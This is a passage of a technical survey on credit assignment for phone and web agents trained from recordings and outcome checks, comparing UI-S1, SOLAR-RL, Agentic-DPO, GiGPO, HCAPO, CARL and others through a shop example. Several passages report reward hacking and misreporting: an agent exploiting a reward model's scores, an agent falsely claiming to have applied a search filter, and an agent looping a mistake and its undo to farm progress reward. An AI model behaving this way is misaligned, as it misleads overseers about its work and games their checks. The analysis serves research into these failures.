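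In a simulator, a developer can test whether a label depends on a fact hidden from the student by changing that fact, keeping everything the student has seen the same, and asking the teacher again. For example, if a prize is behind one of two doors and moving it to the other door changes the label, the student can't learn that label from what it has seen. The developer can then drop the label and train on the final reward at that step, or replace the label with an action that would reveal the fact.

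## Can training return the agent to the reference route?

Solvers and teachers can both label states outside the recording. During training, a developer who has neither can keep the student on recorded screens, where the recorded action still serves as the label. This training requires no live phone or website, but the student never reaches the screens its mistakes would lead to.

### Overwriting a mismatch

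Lu and colleagues take this approach in UI-S1, which applies reinforcement learning to recordings. The student attempts each recorded task several times. At each step it sees a recorded screen, along with a history of its own earlier actions and thoughts. What happens next depends on its action:

- If the action matches the recorded one, the action and its reasoning go into the history, and the next recorded screen appears.
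- If it doesn't match, the training program writes the recorded action into the history instead, and the next recorded screen appears. The researchers call this a patch.
- If it doesn't match and the rollout has used up its patches, the rollout ends.

When the program patches a wrong action, it also has to replace the reasoning that went with it. It can leave the reasoning blank, have another model write it, or have the student write its own after seeing the recorded action. In the last case, the student is prompted to hide that it received a hint. The final version of UI-S1 allows one patch per rollout and leaves the reasoning blank.

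The reward r for a step is UI-S1's matching score (0.1 for form, 0.4 for action type and 0.5 for an exact match), in which each part counts only if the student has earned the parts before it. The return for step t adds discounted rewards from later steps:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The sum uses γ = 0.5 and ends with the first mismatch at or after step t, so a step gets credit for later successes only if the student reached them without a patch.

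Training then compares the attempts at each step and as a whole. The step-level advantage subtracts the average Rₜ of all attempts at that step from each attempt's Rₜ, then divides the result by the standard deviation of those returns. The episode-level advantage does the same with one return for each whole attempt. Training then adds the two advantages with equal weight. The paper describes the episode-level return as the total for the attempt, but also sets it equal to the return at the last step, which under the formula above is only the last step's reward.

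### The shop runs in training

Suppose the student attempts the shop task four times. It follows the recording three times, but on the fourth attempt it presses Reorder on the order page, as in Run B. The program replaces that press with Edit and shows the address form, and the student types the address and saves. The table is based on the assumption that the student's own press receives the reward, although the paper's pseudocode stores the replacement.

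| Step | Reward with Reorder | Return with Reorder | Return in the other attempts | Step-level advantage with Reorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the order list | 1 | 1.63 | 1.94 | −1.7 |
| Open the order | 1 | 1.25 | 1.88 | −1.7 |
| Press Reorder (the others press Edit) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | −1.7 |
| Type the address | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Save | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The other three attempts each get an advantage of about +0.6 on the first three steps. All four attempts open the order list and then the order, so for each of those actions the three positive advantages and the one negative advantage roughly cancel. On the order page the actions differ, so training discourages Reorder and encourages Edit. Without a patch, the fourth attempt would have ended there and given the student no practice at typing the address or saving.

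Like the offline graders, this procedure never executes the press on Reorder, so it gives both versions of Run B the same reward. In Run A, typing into the search box gets only 0.1 because the person clicked at that step, which makes typing the wrong type of action. Pressing Reorder gets 0.5 because it is a click, even though it might place an unwanted order and the search is harmless.

### Results on live phones

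Lu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can read images. The table compares step scores on AndroidControl's recorded screens with success on AndroidWorld's live tasks.

| Training | Static step score | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 14.9% |
| Supervised training | 56.1% | 21.7% |
| Ordinary offline reinforcement learning | 59.0% | 15.7% |
| UI-S1's reinforcement learning alone | 66.8% | 30.4% |
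| Supervised training, then UI-S1's reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 34.0% |

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which shows the student the recorded history at every step, raised the static score by 6.3 points but the live score by less than one. UI-S1's reinforcement learning alone scored 14.7 points higher than the ordinary method on the live test, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors if the results are independent. It also raised a 3B model from 5.0% to 13.1% and a 32B model from 28.3% to 38.9%.

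The paper gives two figures for the full method's gain over the untrained 7B model. The abstract reports 12.0 points, based on a listed score of 22.0% for that model, while the results section reports 19.1 points, based on the 14.9% that the researchers measured with their own prompt. The larger figure probably measures what training added more fairly, since the paper lists the trained versions beside that baseline. But a developer who could have used a better prompt would gain only 12 points.

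The patches account for only part of the improvement. This table shows AndroidWorld scores after reinforcement learning on 1,000 samples.

| Patches allowed | No reasoning | Reasoning by another model | Reasoning by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 34.0% | 24.6% | 31.4% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 25.3% | 31.9% |
| No limit | 34.5% | 24.0% | 32.8% |

Without any patches, the student scored 8.3 points higher than after supervised training. One patch added four points, or fewer than five tasks, which is less than one standard error. One patch without reasoning also helped with 200 samples (from 21.0% to 24.0%) and 500 samples (from 27.2% to 29.1%), so the benefit is probably real but small. The student did worse with patches containing another model's reasoning than with no patches. The researchers attribute this to the difference between that model's style of reasoning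 and the student's.

Credit for later steps seems to matter more than where the return stops. In tests without patches, students trained with γ = 0.5 completed 26.1% to 28.4% of the recorded route before their first mismatch, compared with 20.6% to 23.3% for students trained with γ = 0. With one patch, AndroidWorld success was almost the same whether the return stopped at the first mismatch (28.0%) or continued to the end of the patched run (27.9%).

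### Can a recording predict live success?

Lu and colleagues also propose their stopping measure, Semi-Online Performance, as a substitute for live tests that takes fewer resources. Its overall score averages the share of the route completed and the share of tasks completed with no mismatch. Their evidence is its R² of 0.934 with AndroidWorld, compared with 0.470 for the static test.

R² is the share of the variation in live scores that a straight line through the points accounts for. With few points, it depends heavily on which models the researchers include. The paper lists both the stopping measure and the live score for 11 entries, including the team's own variants. A line through all 11 gives an R² of about 0.57, so the published figure probably comes from a smaller selection. For the nine entries that also have a static score, the stopping measure still does better than the static test,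 with an R² of about 0.71 compared with 0.50, but the gap is much smaller than the published one.

Even a high correlation across models wouldn't show that the measure can guide the training of one model. Strong models tend to do well on most tests, so two measures can agree on which models are strong and still disagree about whether a change improved one of them. In the patch experiments with 1,000 samples, unlimited patches with another model's reasoning gave a stopping score of 22.6, almost the same as the 22.3 without patches, but live success was six points lower.

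### Building runs from separate samples

*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings without patches. The student produces eight independent responses at every recorded screen. The method joins the first response at each screen into one run, the second into another, and so on. It then cuts each run at the first invalid action. A click is valid if it lands close enough to the recorded point, and typed text is valid if it overlaps enough with the recorded text.

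The reward for a whole run is

average step score + length of the run / length of the recording + 1 if the task is complete

The method gives the invalid step a negative reward and adjusts the rewards of the valid steps before it so that the step rewards add up to the run's total reward. Suppose a run presses Reorder at the third step and that press scores zero. Leaving out a small penalty for errors, the total is 2/3 + 3/5 = 1.27. Reorder gets −1, so the two correct steps before it get 1.13 each. A perfect run totals 3, or 0.6 for each of its five steps, so a correct step such as opening the order list earns more in the failed run. The paper also assigns the whole run's reward to every step. If training adds the two rewards, a correct step earns more in the perfect run, 3.6 against 2.4.

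The student started from the same base model as UI-S1 and trained on 15,000 recorded runs with about 94,000 steps. It averaged 33.7% on AndroidWorld over four training runs, almost the same as UI-S1. UI-Venus-Navi-7B, another model trained only on recordings, scored 49.1% after training on 350,000 steps.

Zhou and colleagues compare SOLAR-RL, which uses their rewards, with ordinary GRPO on recorded screens. On tasks of at least 14 steps, GRPO levelled off at a step accuracy of about 58% to 60%, while SOLAR-RL peaked at about 66%. GRPO's training also collapsed after about 600 updates, but SOLAR-RL's did not. This is evidence of more stable training, but it doesn't show how much the rewards help in live apps.

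The student also learned to press Back more reliably, with a precision above 0.8. The paper describes Back as a critical action for correcting errors, but on these screens pressing it counts as correct only where the person pressed it. The student could learn this without ever using Back to undo its own mistakes.

### Preferring the recorded action to a likely mistake

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, don't build runs at all. They treat each recorded step as a separate choice between the expert's action and a mistake the student might make there:

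1. Train the student by behavior cloning, and keep a frozen copy as a reference model.
2. At a recorded state, sample four actions from the current student.
3. Discard any that are malformed or equivalent to the expert's action.
4. Take the remaining action that the student considers most likely, and train the student to prefer the expert's action to it.

The loss for each pair comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of training on pairs of better and worse answers:

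−log σ(β[log(π(a⁺ | s) / π(a⁻ | s)) − log(π_ref(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s))])

Here a⁺ is the expert's action, a⁻ is the student's, π_ref is the reference model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the student favors a⁺ over a⁻ more strongly than the reference model does. The student also keeps training to imitate the expert's action, because otherwise it could reduce the loss while making both actions less likely.

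At the shop's order page, the four samples might be Edit, Reorder, Back and Reorder. The method removes Edit from the samples and, if Reorder is more likely than Back, trains the student to prefer Edit to Reorder. On the start page, it would also train the student against Run A's search, because its equivalence test accepts only the same decision with the same details. Choosing the most likely alternative makes this worse, because a good student's most likely alternative may well be another valid route.

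The table shows success rates on τ-bench's retail tasks. Each figure averages three training runs.

| Training | 2B student | 4B student | 9B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 18.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| Cloning with reformatted examples | 22.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| GRPO with live rollouts | 32.1% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |

For the 9B student, the difference between the last two rows is smaller than the variation between training runs, so Agentic-DPO roughly matches live training on this test. Each of its updates took 1.6 times as long as a behavior cloning update, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. The training data came from released retail trajectories and the test used released retail tasks, so any overlap between the two could inflate the scores of every trained model.

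It's unclear why such a small change to the loss helps so much. Chen and Yuille prove that in a simplified model, if the rejected actions are ordinary samples from the reference model, the preference loss initially pushes the student in the same direction as imitation. In their formula, the preference loss has a weight of β/2, or 0.004, compared with 0.5 for imitation. Yet the 9B student did 17.6 points better with the preference loss than with cloning on the same kinds of reformatted examples. One possible explanation is that imitation has little effect on choices the student already gets right, while comparing the correct action with the student's most likely mistake keeps pushing the two apart.

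In some of the reformatted examples, the program inserts a wrong tool call and an error message before a recorded step, and the student must then choose the recorded action. This gives the student practice with a mistake in its history, but the inserted call changes nothing in the environment. Training on real recoveries requires carrying out the mistake. These examples resemble the version of Run B in which the form closes harmlessly, except that the student doesn't have to close it.

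### What recorded screens leave out

All three methods can teach the student to press Edit instead of Reorder. This is particularly useful when Reorder would place an order that can't be undone, because the student can learn to avoid the purchase without making one. None can teach it to press Back on the reorder form. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their student also can't encounter unexpected pop-ups, screens altered by delays or rare workflows that the recordings lack. Chen and Yuille recommend their method for tasks where the demonstrations cover the important decisions.

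In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a mistake lowers an agent's chance of success when the environment carries it out. They took 312 runs in which an agent had made a recoverable first mistake, restored the phone emulator to the moment before or after it, and had other models continue. GUI-Owl-7B, a model trained to operate phones and computers, succeeded in 40.4% of cases when it started before the mistake and 27.2% when it started after. Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate fell from 36.9% to 29.5%. A patch in UI-S1 continues as if the mistake hadn't happened, so the student doesn't experience this drop.

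They also compared undoing a mistake with leaving it in place and supplying a good next action. Going back to just before the mistake raised success by an average of 8.8 points if the agent had taken at most three steps before it, but by only 3.4 points if the agent had taken seven or more. Supplying a good next action instead of a bad one made little difference early in the run, but raised success by 5.9 points late in the run. So for late mistakes, knowing what to do next may help at least as much as undoing the mistake, and a recording without that mistake can't supply that next action.

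### Why live success can rise anyway

An agent can get better at live tasks without getting better at recovery if it makes fewer mistakes. An agent that avoids mistakes on 90% of steps completes ten steps without a mistake 35% of the time. At 93%, this rises to 48%. Any successful route also counts in a live test, so a student that has learned only the recorded route loses little as long as that route is available.

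Training on the student's own history probably helps too. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves a model in the states it already reaches, because the training examples come from the model's own runs. UI-S1 does this in part. The screens come from the recording, but the actions and thoughts in the history are mostly the student's.

In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the agent had to read a receipt in a photo app and copy the transactions into a file in another app. The student trained with ordinary offline reinforcement learning planned to switch apps and then stopped. The student with only supervised training lost the details and tried to create a file that already existed. UI-S1 kept the date, item and price in its reasoning over 12 steps and wrote them down correctly. The example shows that UI-S1's training can help an agent remember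 details, which is important in a live task, but it doesn't show the agent recovering from a mistake.

Whether UI-S1 also improves recovery is an open question. The base model may already be able to use Back to close an unwanted form, and a model that keeps better track of its task may be more likely to detect its own mistakes. Running UI-S1 and its supervised version from the two starting points in *AndroidFlux*, before and after a mistake, would help to settle this. If UI-S1 outperformed the supervised version by as much after the mistake as before it, its advantage would extend to recovery.

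### Stronger agents and current scores

AndroidWorld scores have risen a lot since UI-S1. Ye, Han and colleagues (2026) compare models in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, where Qwen3.8-Max scores highest at 85.3%, followed by their own model at 84.9%. PhoneBuddy, with only 4 billion parameters, scores 83.2%. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports 82.6% for its agent, though the agent scored only 42.0% on a separate test with physical phones.

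Better starting models explain part of the rise. Ye, Han and colleagues started from a model that scored 71.1% before training. UI-S1's experiments measure the effect of its training on a student that fails most live tasks, so they don't show how much the training would add to a student that already completes most of them.

A test by Ye, Han and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They started with a supervised model that completed 74.9% of tasks on their own phone benchmark. With the same reinforcement learning algorithm, training it on replayed runs gave 73.9%, and training it on live devices gave 82.0%. They argue that replay can only adjust the probabilities of actions already in the data, because the student's own choices have no consequences. This may not be a direct test of UI-S1, which adds the student's own history and credit for later steps, but UI-S1 doesn't show its students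 the consequences of their choices either. Hu and colleagues see semi-online methods as a way to make live training more efficient, since waiting for real screens and networks is slow.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Ye, Han and colleagues list Qwen3.8-27B at 81.9% on AndroidWorld, but when Lim and colleagues ran it from the start on 104 of the 116 tasks, it completed half of them. Even if it had solved all of the other 12, its score would have been only 55%. Lim and colleagues used a different set-up, which can change scores considerably. The 7B model behind UI-S1, for example, scored 14.9% in one set-up and 22.0% in another before any training.

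## Can the final outcome label the steps instead?

A developer who has no solver, no teacher and no way to return the agent to the recording can still let it finish and check the result. The simplest rule gives matching scores while the agent is on the recorded route and waits for the outcome check once it leaves. If k is the first step where the agent's action doesn't match the recorded one, and R is the result of the outcome check (0 or 1), then

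label for step t = 1 if t < k, and R if t ≥ k

With an outcome check that counts the customer's orders as well as reading the address, the shop runs get these labels:

| Run | Before the first mismatch | From the first mismatch on |
|---|---|---|
| A: search box | No steps | 5 steps, all 1 |
| B: Reorder opens a form | 2 steps, both 1 | 5 steps, all 1, including Reorder |
| B: Reorder places an order | 2 steps, both 1 | 5 steps, all 0, including Edit and Save |

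Every step now has a label, and the search in Run A no longer counts as a mistake. The rule also distinguishes the two versions of Run B, which none of the matching rules did. But it can't distinguish the steps after the first mismatch from one another. Pressing Reorder and pressing Edit get the same credit in one version and the same penalty in the other.

The rule also mixes two scales. Before the mismatch, a 1 means the agent copied the person, and after it, a 1 means the task succeeded. Suppose a student finishes only 20% of its runs, whichever way it starts. Opening the order list earns a 1 every time, while using the search box earns 0.2 on average, although both are equally good starts. Adding up the labels can also reward a detour. A run that follows the recording totals 5, but the harmless version of Run B totals 7, because its detour adds two steps that earn a 1 each.

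Using the outcome for every step puts all the labels on one scale. As *TAPO* (2026) describes, GRPO usually does this with agents by giving each action the advantage of its whole run. These labels can still favor the better action on average. If pressing Reorder causes more failures than pressing Edit, its average label will be lower. But each label also reflects luck and the quality of every other step, so the difference takes many runs to appear. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of ways to divide credit among steps, Zhang (2026) judges the approach crude but workable for short runs and increasingly uninformative for long ones. In one bug-fixing set-up that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns. Passing runs can also contain steps that a student shouldn't copy, such as the repeated file reads that made Lauffer and colleagues' smaller student worse.

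### Success rates from repeated runs

To score each step separately, a developer can restore the state before and after every step and run the agent several times from each state, as in the tests of a single suspected mistake. A step's score is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it.

The scores are noisy. If the true success rate from a state is p, the estimate from n runs has a standard error of

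√(p(1 − p) / n)

With eight runs and a success rate near 50%, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25. If a mistake halves the chance of success from 50% to 25%, the estimate from eight runs per state will stay the same or rise about 21% of the time, so the mistake will look harmless or even helpful. Detecting a drop of 10 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 200 runs from each state.

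The number of steps to run also grows quickly. In a 30-step run, an average of about 15 steps remain after each starting point. Running eight continuations from each step therefore takes about 30 × 8 × 15 = 3,600 steps, or 120 times the length of the original run.

This kind of labeling goes back to Math-Shepherd (2023), which applied it to the steps of mathematical solutions. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version that gives a step a 1 if any continuation succeeds and a 0 if none does. This cruder label hides most mistakes. With eight continuations, a step that leaves a 50% chance of success gets a 1 almost every time, one that leaves a 25% chance gets a 1 90% of the time, and one that leaves a 10% chance still gets a 1 57% of the time. A step that cuts the chance of success from 50% to 25% would therefore usually count as correct.

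### Why the environment has to go back too

In mathematics, restoring a state only requires copying the text written so far. An agent's environment also keeps records, which copying the agent's history doesn't restore. Suppose a developer takes the version of Run B with a second order, copies the history up to the press of Back, and gives it to the agent in a fresh copy of the shop. The order page looks right, but the fresh shop contains only one order. The agent edits the address and passes the check nearly every time, so pressing Reorder appears to have done no harm. From the state the agent actually reached, it would have failed every time if nobody could cancel the second order.

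Zhang proves that a comparison of two actions is unbiased if both branches start from the same restored state and share the same later policy, checker and sources of randomness. Without restoration, even the sign of an action's credit can be impossible to determine. Suppose each order has a warehouse status that the agent can't see. The agent happens to press Edit on orders with one status and to open a chat on orders with the other, and every run succeeds. These logs fit a shop where Edit works on every order and chat works only on the ones where the agent used it. They also fit a shop where chat works on every order and Edit works only on the ones where the agent used it. Edit is the better choice in the first shop and chat in the second, so no one can tell from the logs which action is better.

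Live websites can't be restored this way. Even when a developer can copy the environment, the survey recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much their results vary on their own.

### Learning to predict the outcome

A developer can spread the work of labeling steps by training a process reward model on outcomes from many runs. The model predicts a score for each step. Two teams each named their method AgentPRM.

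Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, runs the agent repeatedly from the start of each task, so it needs no restarts from the middle. The label for action a in state s is an average over all the runs that took a in s:

Q̂(s, a) = average of Rₜ

where Rₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t on, discounted by γ. The process reward model learns to predict these labels, the agent then trains to choose actions with high predictions, and the cycle repeats. The state here is the whole history, so two runs share a state only if they have been identical up to that point. Late in a run, the "average" may often be the outcome of a single run.

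A student with 3 billion parameters initially completed 64.9% of 134 unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld. Three rounds of training, with 10,000 runs each, raised its success rate to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. The total gain is more than four standard errors, though the last round added only three tasks. In one experiment, the agent learned to exploit the reward model's predictions. After 400 training steps, its success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its predicted score kept rising. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data to see whether they would disagree once this began, but all their scores rose together.

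Xi and colleagues' method makes use of the predictions themselves to label each run. Let δₜ be the change in the predicted chance of success at step t, with the real outcome replacing the prediction at the end. The estimated advantage of the step is

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later changes count. In the harmless version of Run B, suppose the model predicts an 80% chance of success on the order page, 70% after Reorder, 80% after Back, 90% after Edit and 95% after the address, and the run then succeeds. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, Reorder gets −0.10, which relies entirely on the predictions. With λ = 1 it gets +0.20, because the run did better than the model predicted on the order page. With λ = 0.5 it gets −0.02. A low λ reduces the influence of luck later in the run, but only helps if the predictions are good.

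The reward model also trains on the difference between the labels of neighboring steps, so that it learns which actions make progress as well as which states look promising. Xi and colleagues tested it by having an agent keep eight partial runs at a time, try eight actions from each, and continue with the eight highest-scoring results. With a 3B agent in WebShop, this scored 76.0, compared with 57.0 using a model that judges only whole runs and 54.5 using one that predicts only the chance of success. In BabyAI, their model scored within one point of the one that predicts only the chance of success. They report that their method was more than eight times as compute-efficient as the alternatives. But a search like this has to carry out actions it later rejects, so on a live shop, trying Reorder to see how it scores could place the order.

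### Comparing actions taken on the same screen

Runs of the same task often pass through the same screens, so a developer can compare what happened next without any extra runs. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, call their version of this GiGPO. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent eight times on the same task from the same starting point.
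2. Group all the steps, from any run, that happened in the same environment state.
3. Give each step the final reward, discounted by the number of steps still to come.
4. Subtract the group's average, and in one variant also divide by the standard deviation.
5. Add the result to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole run.

Suppose we compare the recorded route with the harmless version of Run B, and γ is 0.9. On the order page, pressing Edit is followed by two more steps in both runs, so it gets 0.9² = 0.81 each time. Pressing Reorder is followed by four and gets 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. Subtracting the average of the three values, 0.76, leaves +0.05 for each Edit and −0.10 for Reorder, so the method scores the two actions differently even though both led to success. Run B can provide this comparison alone, because it visits the order page twice.

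The comparison fails if states that look the same are actually different. If we replace Run B with the version that places a permanent order, the group contains an Edit worth 0.81 from the recorded route, a Reorder worth 0, and an Edit worth 0 from after the second order. The last two both get −0.27. The method penalizes the second Edit as heavily as the Reorder that did the damage, because it compares that Edit with one from before the damage. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that small differences can make equivalent states look distinct, and suggest grouping similar states as well as identical ones. That would help with harmless differences but could make it easier to miss important ones.

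In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states occurred more than once. Grouping and scoring them took 0.54 seconds in a training cycle of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. The paper gives this as less than 0.002%, apparently a fraction mislabeled as a percentage. Late in training, most groups contained six to eight steps, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a sign that all eight runs were behaving alike. When every run takes the same action in a state, the group contains no other action to compare it with.

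### Scoring steps with hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, ask which actions look more sensible once the outcome is known. In the theory they build on, an action's credit depends on the ratio

h(a | s, final state) / π(a | s)

where π is the agent's usual probability of choosing the action and h is the probability given how the run ended. A ratio above 1 means that the action is more common in runs that end this way. Their method, HCAPO, estimates h by adding the successful final state to the model's prompt and calculating how likely the model would then be to choose each action. The model generates no new text, so this takes only 8.3% of training time.

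However, HCAPO's denominator is the average h over the actions in the run instead of the action's usual probability. This can reverse the ranking. Suppose a successful run includes pressing Save, which the model would do 90% of the time with or without hindsight, and using the search box, whose probability rises from 10% to 50% with hindsight. The original ratios are 1 for Save and 5 for the search. If these are the only two actions, the average h is 70%, so HCAPO's ratios are 1.3 for Save and 0.7 for the search. In successful runs, HCAPO sets negative hindsight scores to zero, so the search gets no extra credit but isn't penalized.

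The method also can't distinguish between the steps of a failed run, because it multiplies the ratio by a reward of zero. In successful runs, it seems to discourage wasted steps. Agents in WebShop averaged about 5.8 steps with HCAPO and 7.8 with GRPO.

### Labeling only the steps that matter

Many steps hardly affect the outcome, so labeling them may waste effort. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 70 questions that an agent answered by searching for information. At each of 294 states, they sampled several different actions, had the agent continue from each with no further randomness, and measured how much the final reward varied. The reward hardly varied at more than half of the states. At about 10% of the states, its standard deviation was above 0.4, and the maximum for a reward between 0 and 1 is 0.5.

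Finding these critical states by repeated runs would take a lot of compute, so CARL looks for states where the agent is unsure what to do. It samples several actions and calculates their entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many choices. It then starts more branches from the states with the highest entropy relative to the number of branches they already have. An action's score is the average reward of the branches that follow it minus the average for the state where it was taken. If one branch from the order page presses Edit and succeeds, and another presses Reorder and fails, the page's average is 0.5, so Edit gets +0.5 and Reorder gets −0.5. States with only one branch contribute nothing to training.

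With a 4B student and a limit of 32 actions per run, CARL trained on 32 actions per question, compared with 115 for GRPO. This is the paper's headline 72% reduction, but CARL had to collect 141 actions per question, compared with GRPO's 115. In a test with shorter runs, choosing branching points at random instead of by entropy lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, so the entropy measure appears to find useful states.

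Entropy can't reveal a confident mistake. If the shop's student nearly always presses Reorder, its entropy on the order page is close to zero, and CARL is unlikely to try anything else there. The experiments also use an environment that is easy to branch, since searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia doesn't change it. Branching from the middle of a shopping task would require copying the shop's records.

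### Working back from the answer

When a question has a known answer, the evidence that leads to it can be used to label the steps. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the question and the verified answer and has it search the web for the facts that connect them. In one example, the answer is the skincare brand CeraVe, and the clues include ceramides (the ingredient behind the name) and L'Oréal (the company that bought the brand).

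The model then uses another prompt to score each step of an agent's run. Each step starts at 1, gains 0.8 for finding or confirming a clue or 0.4 for ruling out a wrong candidate, and loses 0.8 for dismissing a correct clue. Submitting the right answer adds 1, submitting a wrong one subtracts 1, and the total stays between 0 and 2. In the CeraVe example, step 22 scored 1.8 for finding ceramides and linking them to the brand. Step 56 scored 0.2 for returning to a wrong candidate, and step 64 scored 0 for submitting a wrong answer. An outcome check would have given all three steps 0. Across 8,500 training runs, nearly 10% of the steps in failed runs scored above 1, and about 4% of the steps in successful runs scored below 1.

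In the first stage of training, the student imitates all the runs, including failed ones, with each step weighted according to its score. A score of 1.8 gives a weight of 1.66, a score of 1 gives 1, and a score of 0 gives 0.24, so the student still learns to imitate wrong answers a little. The second stage uses the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a low score can discourage a step.

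The method depends on a chain of facts that somebody can trace back from the answer. The task of changing a delivery address has no such chain, and knowing the new address doesn't show whether the agent should have pressed Reorder. The scores are also a model's estimate of whether a step found relevant evidence, and they don't measure whether the agent was more likely to succeed afterwards.

The table compares the four methods with GRPO, which uses one score for the whole run. The figures are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly.

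| Method | Student and test | GRPO | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, two variants | 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 and 90.2 |
| GiGPO, two variants | 7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 and 75.2 |
| HCAPO | 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO | 7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| CARL | 4B, seven sets of questions | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| ABSeeker | 4B, BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 33.5 | 37.3 |

Tan and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from Feng and colleagues' paper, but included only the GiGPO variant that did worse in WebShop. HCAPO does worse than the omitted variant in WebShop and about the same in ALFWorld. The gains are largest in two simulated environments where agents keep returning to the same rooms and pages. These figures all measure success after training, so they don't measure how often the step scores were right. A researcher could find out by restoring a sample of states,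 running the agent a few hundred times from each, and comparing the results with the step scores.

### When the outcome check is wrong

All of these labels depend on the check at the end of the run, which can be a program, like τ-bench's database comparison. WebShop's program gives partial credit for how well the purchased product fits the request, according to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026). When no such program exists, developers often ask a language model to judge the run.

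In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 web-agent runs on five benchmarks. The paper compares their labels with those from the benchmarks' own checks and from 12 language-model judges.

| Checker | Runs it passed that experts also passed | Runs experts passed that it also passed |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, the judge with the fewest wrong passes | 69.8% | 83.1% |

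The rules rejected nearly half of the good runs. One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence failed, because the rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park". On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, experts judged that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 55.1% of the time, but the rules put its success rate at 30.8%. The experts' judgments are also imperfect, since two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs that both reviewed.

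The judges passed too many bad runs. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge reported a purchase. In another run, the agent claimed to have applied a search filter that it had never managed to apply, and the judge accepted the claim.

These errors affect step scores differently from overall success rates. If a checker passes a fraction r of the good runs and f of the bad ones, a state with a true success rate V will appear to have a rate of

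f + (r − f)V

so the difference between two states shrinks by a factor of r − f. If 30% of all runs really succeed, the rules in the table have an f of about 0.05 and a factor of 0.51. A mistake that lowers the chance of success by 25 points appears to lower it by 13, and detecting it takes about three times as many runs. GPT-4o's factor is 0.68, so it would be the better checker for comparing states, even though the rules are safer for choosing runs to imitate.

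That calculation assumes that the checker's errors are unrelated to what the agent did. If they are related, more runs can increase our confidence in a wrong label. An outcome check that reads only the delivery address will pass Run B just as often after the second order as before it, so Reorder will look harmless whether we run eight continuations or 800. Similarly, an agent that learns to write confident summaries could get failed runs past a judge that relies on those summaries.

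Side effects are particularly hard to catch. Lù and colleagues also had the judges report unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects, such as buying products nobody asked for. At most 7.2% of the runs GPT-4o mini flagged had this problem, and it missed between 24% and 68% of the runs that did. For the shop, comparing the whole database with the correct final version would reliably catch the second order. But it would also fail an agent that typed "Mill Ln" for "Mill Lane", unless the developer listed the differences that don't matter.

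## How should a step that undoes a mistake be scored?

A recovery step repairs or undoes the effect of an earlier mistake, as pressing Back does in the version of Run B where Reorder opens a form. Suppose the shop agent has a 60% chance of completing the task from the order page, 30% from the form, and 58% after going Back. The last figure is below 60% because the detour used two of the agent's limited turns. If each step's score is the change in the chance of success, Reorder gets −0.30 and Back gets +0.28. The two scores add up to −0.02, the net change in the chance of success after the detour.

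The table compares this with other ways of scoring the same two steps.

| Scoring rule | Reorder | Back | Whole detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the recording | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome of the whole run, if it succeeds | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome of the whole run, if it fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress only, ignoring losses | 0 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Change in the chance of success | −0.30 | +0.28 | −0.02 |

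If steps are scored by whether they match the reference trajectory, or by the outcome of the run, a Back action gets the same score as the mistake it undoes. Scoring only progress gives the two actions different scores, but it lets an agent raise its total by making a mistake and then undoing it.

### Going in circles for the reward

An agent trained on progress alone can collect that reward repeatedly. If it presses Reorder and goes Back a second time, its chance of success falls from 0.58 to 0.28 and then rises to 0.56, which earns it another 0.28. Two detours earn 0.56, while going straight from the order page to a completed task earns 0.40. In a 30-turn run, the agent can make 12 detours, earning 3.36, and still have time to finish the task.

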